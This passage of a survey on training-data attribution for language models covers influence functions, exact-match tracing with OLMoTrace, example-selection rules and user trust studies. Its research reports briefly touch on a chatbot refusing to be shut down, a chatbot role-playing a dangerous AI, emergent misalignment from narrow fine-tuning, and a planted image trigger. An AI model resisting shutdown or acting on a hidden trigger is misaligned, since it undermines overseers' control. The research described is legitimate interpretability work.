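Retraining is the best available way to check whether certain examples caused a model's answer. However, most retraining experiments remove random subsets of the training data or change average behaviour over hundreds of queries. Few remove the handful of examples that a user would see for one answer and measure the effect on that answer.

Even a method that passes every such test may produce an unhelpful list. Suppose 10,000 training examples support an answer about equally. The scores could predict the effect of removing any random hundred of them almost perfectly, but the top four would account for only about 0.04% of the support. A user who saw only those four could not tell that the other 9,996 mattered about as much.

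The examples may also be hard to interpret. In Lee's experiments, step-by-step arithmetic was overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. A user shown four such blocks as the reason for an answer might conclude that this kind of text helps the model, without knowing that the most harmful blocks looked much the same.

Retraining also treats right and wrong answers alike: removing the supporting examples changes a wrong answer just as surely as a right one.

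## Case studies on large language models and tools in use

Retraining a large language model to check one list of passages is too expensive for nearly everyone, so most investigators have instead read the top-ranked passages and looked for what they share with the model's output. This can show what kind of text a model seems to have drawn on, but the conclusions depend heavily on the reader's judgement.

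### From shared words to shared ideas

Grosse and colleagues studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one query, a chatbot solved a school problem: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so she sold 72 altogether. For the smallest model, they print a passage from a lawsuit over a fatal accident, which discusses whether the clips securing an elevator car were safety devices. It shares the word "clips" with the query but contains no arithmetic. For the largest model, they print a passage on why people's friends tend to have more friends than they do, which adds up the friends of four girls and calculates averages.

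Another user persuaded the chatbot to give false answers, and it replied that Justin Bieber was prime minister of Canada and had made Nickelback the official government band. The smallest model's top 50 passages all contained keywords from the reply, such as "Nickelback", while the largest model's included political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures. The models differed less for simple facts, and the top 100 passages often contained the necessary information for models of every size.

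Grosse and colleagues also tested whether influence crosses languages. They took the ten English passages with the highest scores for two queries, the refusal to be shut down and a sentence on what water is made of, and scored them again after translating the queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model the English passages had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size. This is stronger evidence than the printed examples because an English passage shares few words with a Korean query, though the test covers only two queries.

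Later papers describe influence functions in different ways. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) cite Grosse's team for the finding that larger models rely on more abstractly related text. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that scoring a single reply biases the list of influential training text towards shared wording, although they cite other work for this. Grosse's results support the point about abstractly related text for the 52-billion-parameter model and the point about shared wording for the 810-million-parameter one, so neither is true of influence functions in general.

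The list also depends on which layers the score covers. One query completed the sentence "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". When Grosse and colleagues scored only the upper third or only the lower third of the largest model's layers, the top passage named the index. When they scored only the middle third, the top passage discussed trade deficits, consumer confidence and house prices but didn't name the index.

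### How much the top passages account for

The highest scores roughly follow a power law, so a few passages score far above the rest. But influence is still spread over many passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of the five million scanned passages (50,000 passages) accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

Individual passages had small effects. On Grosse's scale, a score of 1 means that one more copy of the passage in the training data would raise the log-probability of the whole reply by 1, making the reply about 2.7 times as likely. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage scored above 1 in the plots for the largest model, which covered eight queries. The passage about the four girls scored 0.081, so another copy would have made the answer about Natalia's clips roughly 8% more likely. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the replies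 they examined came from many passages combined.

Apart from famous quotations, Grosse and colleagues found no clear case of the chatbot copying a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph. They ran six queries with quotations to check that their method could detect copying, and it did every time. For the opening of *Anna Karenina* and part of the Gettysburg Address, the top 100 passages all contained nearly identical text. A word search would presumably have found the same passages.

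### A pattern that led to an experiment

Grosse and colleagues noticed that the most influential passages for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" always gave the office before the name. To test whether the order mattered, they wrote and scored their own passages. These used invented facts, such as that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, so that the model could not already know the answer.

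Passages that gave the office before the name scored highly, however they were worded. Passages that gave the name first scored considerably lower, and deleting the office from them made no further difference. The remaining influence apparently came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" alone.

Translation showed a similar effect. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, most of the top 100 passages also had the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that reversing the order cut the scores by at least a factor of ten, although the score in their printed example fell only from 0.116 to 0.030. Mandarin text alone scored 0.020.

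They suggest that the model represents words it has read in its lower layers and words it is about to predict in its upper layers, so an update to one need not affect the other. The experiment is a good example of following up a pattern in the lists, but it tested the scores and not training itself. Training might still transfer a fact from one word order to the other through changes that influence functions miss.

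### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC to ask whether language models solve mathematical problems by recalling answers or by applying a method. They scored five million pretraining documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens, for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. Some of the reasoning questions required finding the slope of a line. The others required calculating a two-step sum for one model and solving a linear equation for the other.

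The researchers then looked for the answers in each question's top 500 documents, using keywords, a more capable language model and their own reading. They also looked in the top 100 for documents that explained how to calculate a slope.

| Finding | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Answers to reasoning questions found in the top 500 | 2 | 0 |
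| Slope questions (of 20) with a method in the top 100 | 16 | 20 |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found the answer to an intermediate step elsewhere in the sample, in documents outside the top 500. The influential documents more often showed how to do the calculation. One contained a JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line through two points.

A document's score for one reasoning question also tended to predict its score for others that needed the same procedure with different numbers. The correlations were highly significant, but their size matters more, because with five million documents even a correlation of 0.0025 would pass the reported threshold. They were largest for the 35-billion-parameter model on slope questions. Questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly showed no correlation, which is evidence that the scores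 reflect more than the questions' wording. However, Ruis and colleagues attribute some of the correlation to how the steps were formatted.

Ruis and colleagues sampled only part of the pretraining data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample. They think this unlikely for such simple mathematics, but call their findings "evidence, and not proof". They also tested their method by retraining a 7-billion-parameter model after removing some of its fine-tuning documents. Removing the most influential documents reduced accuracy more than removing random ones or those with the most similar gradients. This supports the method, but not the particular lists of pretraining documents.

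Ruis and colleagues chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong. The smaller model's 55% is 22 of the 40 questions. If the search counted only correct answers, the model had got at least two of those 22 questions wrong. A document that contradicts the model could be very useful to someone judging its answer, but few users would look through 500 documents to find it.

### Scoring a concept instead of a reply

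A query's loss depends on every word of the reply, including words that have nothing to do with what the investigator wants to explain. Kowal and colleagues replace the loss with the strength of a concept inside the model. They choose a direction v in the model's internal representations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", and measure how far the representation a(x) of a text x points in that direction:

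f_v(x) = v · a(x)

The influence of training example z on the concept is then

I_v(z) = −∇f_v(x)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The minus sign makes a positive score mean that z strengthens the concept.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on four fine-tuning datasets, which contained biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics. Half of the examples in each dataset were harmless. Fine-tuning on such narrow material can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the model. Another language model then rated the new model's replies for "evil" on a scale from 0 to 100.

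With Qwen2.5-7B, removing examples by Concept Influence lowered the rating more than removing them by ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top-ranked 10% to 20% of examples sometimes produced a worse model than training on all of them. On the insecure code dataset, training on all the examples gave a rating near 1, while training on a subset chosen by influence gave a rating about ten times as high.

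Kowal and colleagues also derived two faster approximations. Vector Filter scores each training example by v · a(z), which measures how strongly the example itself expresses the concept. Projection Difference subtracts from this score the same measure for the reply the model would have given before fine-tuning. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter and 142 with Projection Difference, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence and 1,161 for ordinary influence functions. The times for the last two don't include fitting the curvature. Vector Filter sometimes failed on the mathematical mistakes, which have little obvious connection to "evil".

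On real conversations, however, Vector Filter did best. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations in the public OpenAssistant collection raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" rating of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on the smallest subsets and better on subsets larger than 10% of the data.

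These results are useful for cleaning a dataset but tell us less about explanations. Vector Filter is closer to a nearest-neighbour search than to an influence function. The investigator also chooses the concept in advance, so the list shows what strengthened that concept, not what produced a particular reply.

One reply in the study gave advice on violent revenge and mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions gave high scores to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence gave high scores to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The second list looks more sensible, but the legal examples might still belong in a faithful account of the reply.

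### Exact matches in OLMoTrace

In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, put a tool called OLMoTrace on its public website so that ordinary users could see training text beside a chatbot's replies. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. It searches for exact matches and does not estimate influence. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

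1. Starting from each position in the reply, find the longest run of tokens that occurs word for word in the training data. Discard runs that lie inside longer ones or continue past the end of a sentence.
2. Multiply together how common each token in a run is, and keep the runs with the lowest products, which tend to be long or unusual. A reply of 458 tokens keeps 23 runs.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each run.
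4. Merge overlapping runs into one highlight, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the reply together as the search text.

The training data of the largest supported model, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool can search them quickly because its index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. In a test on 98 conversations, retrieving the matches took 4.46 seconds on average on a machine with 40 terabytes of fast storage and no graphics processors. At the speed assumed earlier, a single A100 would need about 190 years to compute the model's gradients over the same data once.

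In one of Liu's examples, the model writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". A user can click the highlighted phrase, read a training document that contains it and often follow a link to the original web page. This may help the user check the claim, even if the document had no effect on the model. But false statements can also have exact matches. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the reply, or as evidence or citations for it, though they also describe shared wording as a sign that a document was probably influential.

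Another of their examples makes that assumption look doubtful. The model solved a competition problem, and OLMoTrace found one line of its calculation word for word in the training data. The line shows that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. Liu and colleagues present this as a way to trace how the model learned mathematics. However, Ruis and colleagues found steps of their models' calculations in documents that did not rank among the most influential, so the line OLMoTrace found may not have influenced the model much.

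Exact matches may also miss the part of a reply that a user cares about. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to an OLMo model's answers to moral questions. About 86% of the matched tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself. A small change in wording can also hide a source completely. In preliminary tests on computer code with renamed variables, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did well on extracts of seven tokens. On extracts longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results.

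Liu and colleagues measured how relevant the displayed documents were, but not whether they helped people judge replies. On a scale from 0 to 3, an expert's ratings averaged 1.90 for the first document and 1.43 for the top five. The team then adjusted the settings using ratings from a language model, which averaged 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the top five in the final version.

### Why most chatbots show no training text

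Most developers of large models do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot build a tool like OLMoTrace for them. The developers could build one, since exact matching needs only the data and a fairly modest machine. But Liu and colleagues point out that such a tool makes copyrighted text, personal information and toxic material in the training data easier to find, which may be reason enough not to offer one. Influence scores are harder to provide, even for a company willing to disclose everything, because they require more computation.

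Some chatbots show sources other than their training data. Perplexity, for example, retrieves documents and gives them to the model before it answers. Google's Gemini app can compare a finished reply with current search results. Both can help users check facts, but neither shows what the model learned from in training.

### When a list looks right

Readers can easily mistake a list of relevant passages for a list of the most influential ones. Suppose 5,000 of five million scanned passages are about machines that want to survive, and a chatbot refuses to be shut down. Any score that favours this topic will put four plausible passages at the top, even if it ranks the 5,000 in random order. A reader can see that the method has found the topic, but not whether those four passages affected the response more than the other 4,996.

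Grosse and colleagues hired crowdworkers to summarise the top passages for seven queries and explain how each passage related to its query. The workers found most of the passages relevant, but they saw no random passages or word-search results for comparison, and people asked to explain a relationship will often find one.

Researchers can make lists look even better by choosing which examples to print. For the problem about Natalia's clips, Grosse and colleagues skipped five of the smallest model's passages because they only repeated words such as "add". For the largest model, they skipped the top-ranked passage, a solution to a trigonometry problem, and printed the second. For a query about computer code, they chose the third "to highlight an interesting case". They disclose these choices, and most of the passages skipped for the largest model were also relevant, but the printed examples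 are not a fair sample of what a user would see.

Reading only the top of a ranking can also mislead. Ruis and colleagues found that code was overrepresented both among the documents that most supported their models' reasoning and among those that most opposed it, as step-by-step arithmetic was in Lee's experiments. The top document for one reasoning question was unrelated to it. This could be an error or a real influence, as could the passages that Grosse's team excluded as spurious.

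A list of the most influential training passages sometimes fits two explanations of a model's behavior. When a chatbot played the part of a dangerous AI, Grosse's team found that the top passages were mostly science fiction or articles about AI risk. They took this as weak evidence that the model was imitating such text and not planning. But they acknowledge that an ability to plan could have come from a great many passages, none influential enough to reach the top. In that case, the list might have looked the same even if the model was planning.

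Kowal and colleagues warn that people who read top examples may disagree with one another, miss patterns or see what they expect to see. A fairer test would mix passages chosen by influence functions, by BM25 and at random, without telling readers which method chose each one. Even then, readers could judge only whether a passage was relevant. To find out whether it affected the output, researchers have to retrain the model without it.

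## Choosing which few examples to show

Even if influence scores were perfectly accurate, someone would still have to choose which examples to show, because the method scores thousands or millions of training examples and a person will read perhaps four or ten. The usual rule is to show the highest-scoring examples. But then the same few unusual examples appear for many different queries, near-copies of one example can fill the whole list, and the user sees nothing that counted against the answer.

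### The same outliers for many queries

In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) trained a small network to recognise objects in photographs and listed the five most supportive training images for each of 10,000 test images. Only 4,869 different images filled the 50,000 places on these lists. In a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the training images that ranked first for at least one test image were mostly ones the model got wrong, and it gave their labels an average probability of only 0.17.

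The influence formula tends to give large scores to training examples with large gradients, because adding weight to such an example changes the parameters a lot, which changes the loss on almost any query. In a logistic regression with two classes, the size of an example's gradient is proportional to one minus the probability the model assigns to its label. If the label gets 0.17, the gradient is about twelve times as large as that of a similar example whose label gets 0.93.

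Another of their networks classified surnames by origin and labelled "Vasyukov" as Russian. The six names with the highest influence scores, including Tokovoi, Bakai and Jugai, were all Russian names that the network misclassified as Japanese. A developer might want to know about those mistakes, but they would hardly help a user who wondered why the network classified Vasyukov as Russian.

### Dividing by the size of an example's effect

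RelatIF, short for relative influence, finds the example whose reweighting could change the query's loss the most while shifting the model's parameters by at most a distance δ.

Changing the weight of z by ε changes the query's loss by about ε I(z, q) in size, and moves the parameters by ε‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖. The limit therefore caps ε at δ/‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖. Since δ is the same for every example, the ranking depends only on

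R(z, q) = I(z, q) / ‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖

A variant limits how much a training example can change the model's losses overall. It divides the example's influence on the prediction by √I(z, z), where I(z, z) is the example's influence on its own loss.

The division removes the size of an example's effect on the parameters and keeps only its direction. In the earlier model that predicts the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the scores for the query 5 were −3, −2, −1 and 6. RelatIF turns them into −1, −1, −1 and 1, because a single parameter can only go up or down. A network's parameters can move in many more directions, so the scores can still separate examples that change the model in a way specific to the query from those that change it a lot in general. RelatIF also requires computing the denominator for every training example, which Barshan and colleagues did with approximations similar to K-FAC.

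For Vasyukov, RelatIF chose names such as Gasyukov, Tsayukov and Haryukov. For the 10,000 photographs, its top-five lists contained more than 26,000 different images.

These lists look better, but they may be less faithful. To check, Barshan and colleagues removed the top-ranked training image for each of 100 handwritten digits and retrained the logistic regression with the same seed. Removing plain influence's choice raised the query's loss by 0.0106 on average, compared with about 0.0085 for RelatIF's choice and 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour. With standard errors of about 0.0025, the gap between the first two could be due to chance, so RelatIF lost little or no faithfulness in this simple model. Removing its choice also moved the parameters only a tenth as far as removing plain influence's choice.

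In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) found a much larger drawback to RelatIF. They planted labelling rules in a collection of text messages, such as "all French messages are spam", added some exceptions, and confirmed that a classifier had learned the rules. An explanation of how the classifier labelled a French message should then list French messages, including some of the exceptions. Depending on the length of the list, 76% to 82% of the messages listed by plain influence fell under the relevant rule, compared with 20% to 30% for RelatIF. Exceptions have a high loss because they break the rule, so RelatIF ranks them lower.

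The test counts any French message as correct, whether or not removing it from the training data would change the prediction. A plain similarity search, which the comparison left out, would probably have done well too. RelatIF did best on a measure with the same weakness, the average similarity between the examples and the query. On photographs of dogs and fish, RelatIF scored 0.68 to 0.76, compared with 0.50 to 0.52 for plain influence, but a nearest-neighbour list would score highest by definition.

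### Near-duplicates

Removing outliers would not have helped with the spam message whose four most influential training messages were nearly identical. Each of the four gets a high score, and ranking examples by their individual scores doesn't account for what the user has already seen.

*DIVINE* (Bhatt, Chien and colleagues, 2021) adds a reward for variety. It chooses the set of examples S that maximises I(S) + γR(S), where I(S) is the sum of the influence scores, R(S) increases as the examples become less alike, and γ sets the weight given to variety. A greedy procedure builds the set by repeatedly adding the example that raises the total most. Unlike RelatIF, this rule does nothing to limit outliers, so if outliers have the highest influence scores, the user is shown a varied set of outliers.

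Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score the set as a whole. Their measure, information loss, is how much more uncertain the model's output on the query becomes when the set is left out of the training data. A trained network gives one fixed output, with no such uncertainty, so they replace it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which two examples are related if their gradients are similar.

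Information loss takes a lot of computation because it requires conditioning on nearly all the training data. The procedure therefore also uses information gain, the uncertainty a set of examples would remove if it were the only training data. It picks the example that removes the most uncertainty, recalculates how much more each remaining example would remove, and repeats.

Suppose the query and all the messages have variance 1, and the noise variance is 0.1. Four identical messages each have covariance 0.8 with the query. A different message, unrelated to those four, has covariance 0.5 with the query. The first copy reduces the query's variance by 0.58. A second copy would then remove only 0.03 more, while the different message would remove 0.23, so the different message comes next.

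Whether the procedure avoids duplicates depends heavily on the noise setting. With a noise variance of 10, a second copy removes 0.048 and the different message only 0.023. The procedure therefore picks all four copies first, as an ordinary ranking would. Tailor and colleagues prove that information gain and information loss agree when the noise is large, but the rule also stops avoiding duplicates at that point. They choose the setting by testing values from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶ on held-out data.

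In one test, 50 training images per class were given a small black-and-white pattern in the corner and the wrong label, so the model misclassified any new image with the pattern. For such an image, the 50 training images ranked highest by information loss included virtually all of the 50 responsible. EK-FAC influence scores found 6% of them. A nearest-neighbour search on the model's internal representations found 98.5%, so a much simpler method gave most of the improvement over influence functions. Information loss also has no sign, so it doesn't show which examples supported the answer and which opposed it.

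### Supporting and opposing examples

In *AIDE*, Nematov and colleagues sort the training examples into four groups by the sign of their influence and by whether their label matches the model's prediction. The groups are shown here for a message that the model has marked as spam.

| Group | Influence on the verdict | Training messages in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Positive | Spam that made "spam" more likely |
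| Support by contrast | Positive | Ham that made "spam" more likely |
| Oppose | Negative | Ham that made "spam" less likely |
| Oppose by contrast | Negative | Spam that made "spam" less likely |

A ham message can support a spam verdict by teaching the model what ham looks like, if the new message looks different. The procedure is:

1. Compute the influence scores and sort the examples into the four groups.
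2. Keep only the extreme scores, those more than three interquartile ranges above the upper quartile or below the lower one. (The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the scores.)
3. Build a short list from each group, one example at a time, to maximise Σ(0.2|I| + 0.8P) + 0.5D. Here P is an example's similarity to the query, and D is 1 minus the average similarity between the examples on the list.
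4. Show the groups that suit the user's purpose. To interpret a right prediction, show "support" and "support by contrast". To clarify an ambiguous one, show "support" and "oppose". To investigate a wrong one, show all four.

Step 3 weights similarity heavily, so it is close to a nearest-neighbour search among strongly influential examples. An outlier can still appear if it resembles the query, which is why AIDE did well with the planted rules. In its "support" lists, 88% to 99% of the messages followed the rule, and in its "oppose" lists, 80% to 90% of the messages were exceptions.

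One ambiguous message said that in about 40 years there would be thousands of old ladies with tattoos. The model marked it as spam, which matched its label in the dataset. The supporting examples included other humorous observations about life, also labelled spam, while the opposing examples were ordinary chat labelled ham (not spam). A user could infer that whoever labelled the data treated jokes of this kind as spam. This is easier to see from supporting and opposing examples together than from supporting examples alone.

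With two classes, finding the opposing examples requires no extra computation. If the model gives its chosen label a probability p, an example's influence on the other label is −p/(1 − p) times its influence on the chosen one, so the examples that most strongly oppose "spam" are also the ones that most strongly support "ham". With more classes, a developer has to choose a rival label and score the examples for it separately. Barshan and colleagues did this for a picture that their network labelled a bird, with "plane" a close second. They put the training images that supported each label side by side and judged from the resemblance that the picture showed a plane. A chatbot's free-form reply may have no obvious rival to score.

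AIDE's choice of groups is also a problem for anyone deciding whether to trust a prediction, because the user must first say whether the prediction is right, wrong or ambiguous. Someone who wrongly believes a prediction is right will see only the two groups that support it. Treating every prediction as ambiguous would avoid this but make the list longer.

### Scoring a selection without retraining

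Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, propose a way to compare selection rules without retraining the model. Their selection relevance score measures how well a blend of the selected examples' gradients reproduces the query's gradient. If g is the query's gradient and g₁ to g_k are those of the selected examples, the score for one query is

10 log₁₀ (‖g‖² / ‖g − Σ tᵢgᵢ‖²)

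The weights tᵢ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. They come from an ordinary least-squares fit, adjusted afterwards to meet those two conditions. A score of 0 decibels (dB) means that the blend matches the query gradient no better than a gradient of zero would, and 10 dB means that the squared error is a tenth of the query gradient's squared length.

They fine-tuned three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on a collection of instructions and replies. They compared selection rules on 1,000 queries, using about 86,600 candidate examples and two influence methods, DataInf and a gradient-similarity method called LESS. The table gives the average scores for lists of ten. The coverage rule, which they devised, chooses from the 100 top-ranked examples so that as many of those 100 as possible have a similar example on the list, while still giving weight to the ranking.

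| Selection rule | Ranked by influence (dB) | Ranked by BM25 (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest scores, ignoring sign | −22.9 to −22.3 | 22.2 |
| Most supportive | −21.8 to −21.5 | – |
| AIDE, without its use of labels | −20.7 to −20.4 | 22.1 |
| Coverage rule, equal balance | −20.3 to −20.2 | 30.0 |
| Random | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Smallest scores, ignoring sign | −0.1 | −1.0 |

The usual rule did far worse than random choice, and the *least* influential examples did best of all the influence-based lists. Schoenegger and Roth argue that this is because removing those examples is least likely to change the prediction. Gradient length is a simpler explanation. A score of −22 dB is possible only if the blend is more than ten times as long as the query's gradient, while a blend of tiny gradients always scores close to 0 dB, however irrelevant the examples are. A list could therefore score badly because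 it is full of high-loss examples, or well because its examples have tiny gradients. Schoenegger and Roth did try other conditions on the weights in preliminary experiments and saw no substantial change in the rankings.

To validate the score, they trained each model for one more step on the selected examples and checked whether its original reply became more likely than after a step on random examples. The correlation between this result and the relevance score was only 0.09 over all selections, but 0.58 among those above 0 dB. They take this as evidence that a sufficiently high score predicts real support. But their breakdown by method shows that this holds only for BM25, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.53. For the two influence methods, the correlations above 0 dB were negative, from −0.06 to −0.42. The score is therefore poor evidence for choosing between influence-based lists, although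 it shows how little these lists have in common with lists based on shared words.

### Readable lists and faithful ones

Every remedy changes what the list shows. RelatIF ranks first the example whose effect is most specific to the query, which may not be the example with the largest effect. A developer can accurately describe the list in those terms, but a heading such as "the examples that most influenced this answer" would be false. Leaving out an influential example matters most when it is mislabelled and really did cause a mistake, because a visibly wrong label is one of the few things a list can show that could warn the user. But if the same mislabelled example appears beside hundreds of right answers, users may learn to ignore it.

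Making the examples more similar to the query could also increase overreliance. Suppose a filter wrongly marks a genuine message from a bank as spam. A plain influence list might contain odd, unrelated messages that make the user hesitate. RelatIF might replace them with fraudulent messages about bank accounts, which seem to justify the verdict. Both lists support the model's answer, but the one with more plausible examples is more persuasive. Adding opposing examples might help, but showing four on each side could make the evidence look evenly split even when the model gives its verdict a probability of 0.99.

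The automatic measures compare gradients, embeddings and labels, so they cannot show whether readers notice a wrong label, understand why a ham message supports a spam verdict, or reject more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones. Barshan and colleagues left a user study to later work, Schoenegger and Roth considered one beyond their scope, and the 33 volunteers who rated AIDE did not compare it with any other method.

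## Experiments that showed influential examples to people

Few experiments have tested how seeing examples ranked by influence affects people's judgement. These have mostly measured trust, self-reported understanding or success at finding a planted fault. As of October 2026, no published experiment with influence-ranked examples appears to have counted separately how often people accepted a model's right and wrong outputs, for either a language model or a classifier. The existing experiments give some clues about what those counts might be.

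### Trust in predictions about water pipes

In *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues asked 22 people to play the manager of a water company and decide which pipes to replace. Most were researchers or students, with an average age of 30. The predictions came from two neural networks trained on the failure records of 9,062 real pipes. For each pipe, participants first read that the model predicted it would fail next year, and that the model's accuracy was either 90% or 55%. An accuracy of 55% is little better than tossing a coin, since the model only predicts whether a pipe will fail.

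Participants then saw one of four displays: the ten training pipes with the highest influence scores, the ten with the lowest, both sets, or no examples. The examples appeared on a chart with a vertical axis for each attribute, such as a pipe's size, length, age and number of past failures. Each pipe was a line across the axes, and a thicker line meant more influence. The line for the pipe in question was red, so participants could see how closely the other lines followed it. The last axis showed whether each pipe had failed in the year being checked.

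After two practice rounds, each participant made 16 decisions, seeing each of the four displays twice with each of the two models. After each decision, participants rated their trust in the prediction from 1 to 9. Sensors recorded their skin conductance, which rises with arousal, and the pulse of blood through a finger. Zhou and colleagues rescaled the ratings so that each person's lowest became 0 and highest became 1.

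With the 90% model, people trusted predictions more when they saw the top ten pipes than when they saw no examples (p < 0.001) or the bottom ten (p < 0.001). Showing both sets also raised trust compared with showing none (p < 0.004). With the 55% model, trust did not differ significantly among the four displays. Participants trusted the 90% model more than the 55% model with every display, even when they saw no examples.

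The paper shows the average ratings only in charts, but its test statistic gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Kendall's W measures how much people agree in ranking the displays, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). For the 90% model, it comes to 0.16 if the two rounds are counted separately and 0.33 if they are combined. The effect therefore seems real, but it varied a lot between people.

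The bodily signals add little evidence. Zhou and colleagues extracted 22 measures from them and, for the 90% model, report significant differences between displays on three. With 22 measures tested at the 5% level, about one significant difference is expected by chance, and two of the three, the mean and variance of the pulse peaks, are closely related. The pattern also doesn't match the trust ratings. The pulse measures were lower when participants saw both sets than when they saw only the top ten, although both displays had raised trust. None of the measures differed significantly between the two models, but the trust ratings did.

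### Calibration or a boost

These results can be read as a sign of good calibration, since the examples raised trust in the good model and had no detectable effect on trust in the poor one. On this reading, people looked at the influential pipes and found them convincing only when the model was good.

However, participants had just read each model's accuracy, and they trusted the 90% model more even without examples, so the accuracy figures alone could explain how they told the models apart. The examples may have made people more comfortable with a prediction they already had reason to accept, without giving them new reason to doubt a bad one. Zhou and colleagues also did not test whether the effect of the examples differed between the models. The effect was significant for one model and not for the other, but that does not show that it differed.

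The ratings for the 55% model fit the less favourable reading better. If the examples had helped people see how weak that model was, they should have trusted it less with examples than without them, but the researchers found no significant drop. With only 22 participants, they could have missed a small one. The rescaling also hides how much people trusted the weaker model in absolute terms, because someone who gave ratings between 6 and 9 looks the same as someone who used the whole scale.

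Even a clear difference between the models would not show that people could identify wrong predictions. A model with 90% accuracy still makes mistakes, and the top ten pipes may have raised trust in those as much as in its correct predictions. Participants' decisions about whether to replace each pipe could have measured reliance, but the paper analyses only the ratings and the signals. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that influential examples can raise trust, but none that they help people trust the right predictions.

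The researchers wanted to raise trust. Their first hypothesis was that showing influence would increase it, and none of their hypotheses was about making users warier. They conclude that interfaces should let users see the most influential training examples, "therefore boosting user trust". A shorter paper, *Effects of Influence on User Trust in Predictive Decision Making* (2019), states the same aim and reports the same main finding.

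It is also unclear whether influence mattered or only similarity. Zhou and colleagues treat the top ten training pipes as the most similar to the one in question and the bottom ten as the least similar, although an influential example need not be a similar one. A nearest-neighbour search might have produced an equally persuasive chart. Zhou and colleagues also do not explain how they handled the sign of the scores. If they ranked the scores from most positive to most negative, the bottom ten would be the pipes that counted most strongly against the prediction, rather than irrelevant ones. Lower trust after seeing those pipes would then be a sensible response to contrary evidence.

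### What users reported about AIDE

Nematov and colleagues asked people whether influential examples helped them. They recruited 33 unpaid volunteers, from master's students to professors, to judge AIDE, their method of sorting examples into supporting and opposing groups. Three described themselves as experts in machine learning, 13 as advanced, 12 as intermediate and five as beginners. After an explanation of the task and method, participants saw a correct, a wrong and an ambiguous prediction, each with the groups of examples that AIDE chooses for that situation. They then answered ten questions, mostly on a five-point scale, about matters such as clarity, relevance and whether each group improved their understanding.

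Most answers were favourable. For the correct prediction, 31 of the 33 agreed that the explanation helped them to understand it. The number fell to 26 for the wrong prediction and 24 for the ambiguous one, which are the cases where a user most needs help. Less experienced participants had more difficulty with the wrong prediction: 12 of the 17 intermediates and beginners found the explanation helpful, compared with 14 of the 16 others. Almost everyone, 32 of 33, agreed that the contrast between groups helped. (These numbers come from the paper's answer-by-answer counts, which differ slightly from its summary percentages.)

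These are only self-reports, since participants did not have to predict the model's output, decide whether to accept it or find its mistakes. The study also handled correct, wrong and ambiguous predictions separately, with different instructions for each, so it could not test whether the examples would help participants tell which predictions were wrong.

The study had no control group and did not compare AIDE with another method. Nematov and colleagues explain that AIDE shows more information than other methods, so participants who saw it alongside another might guess which one the researchers preferred and answer accordingly. Giving each method to a different group would avoid this, but they considered their sample too small for that. Without a comparison, the 31 favourable answers out of 33 could reflect the quality of the examples, the explanation that came before them, or the volunteers'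 politeness.

Nematov and colleagues used AIDE to investigate why one of their models had mistaken a photograph of a fish for a dog. The most influential examples on both sides of the decision all had people in them, which suggested that the model was treating people as a sign of dogs. When the researchers looked at other fish that the model had misclassified, they found people in those photographs too. This is a promising example of how a diagnosis might work, but the researchers already knew that the prediction was wrong.

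### Finding a fault without knowing what to look for

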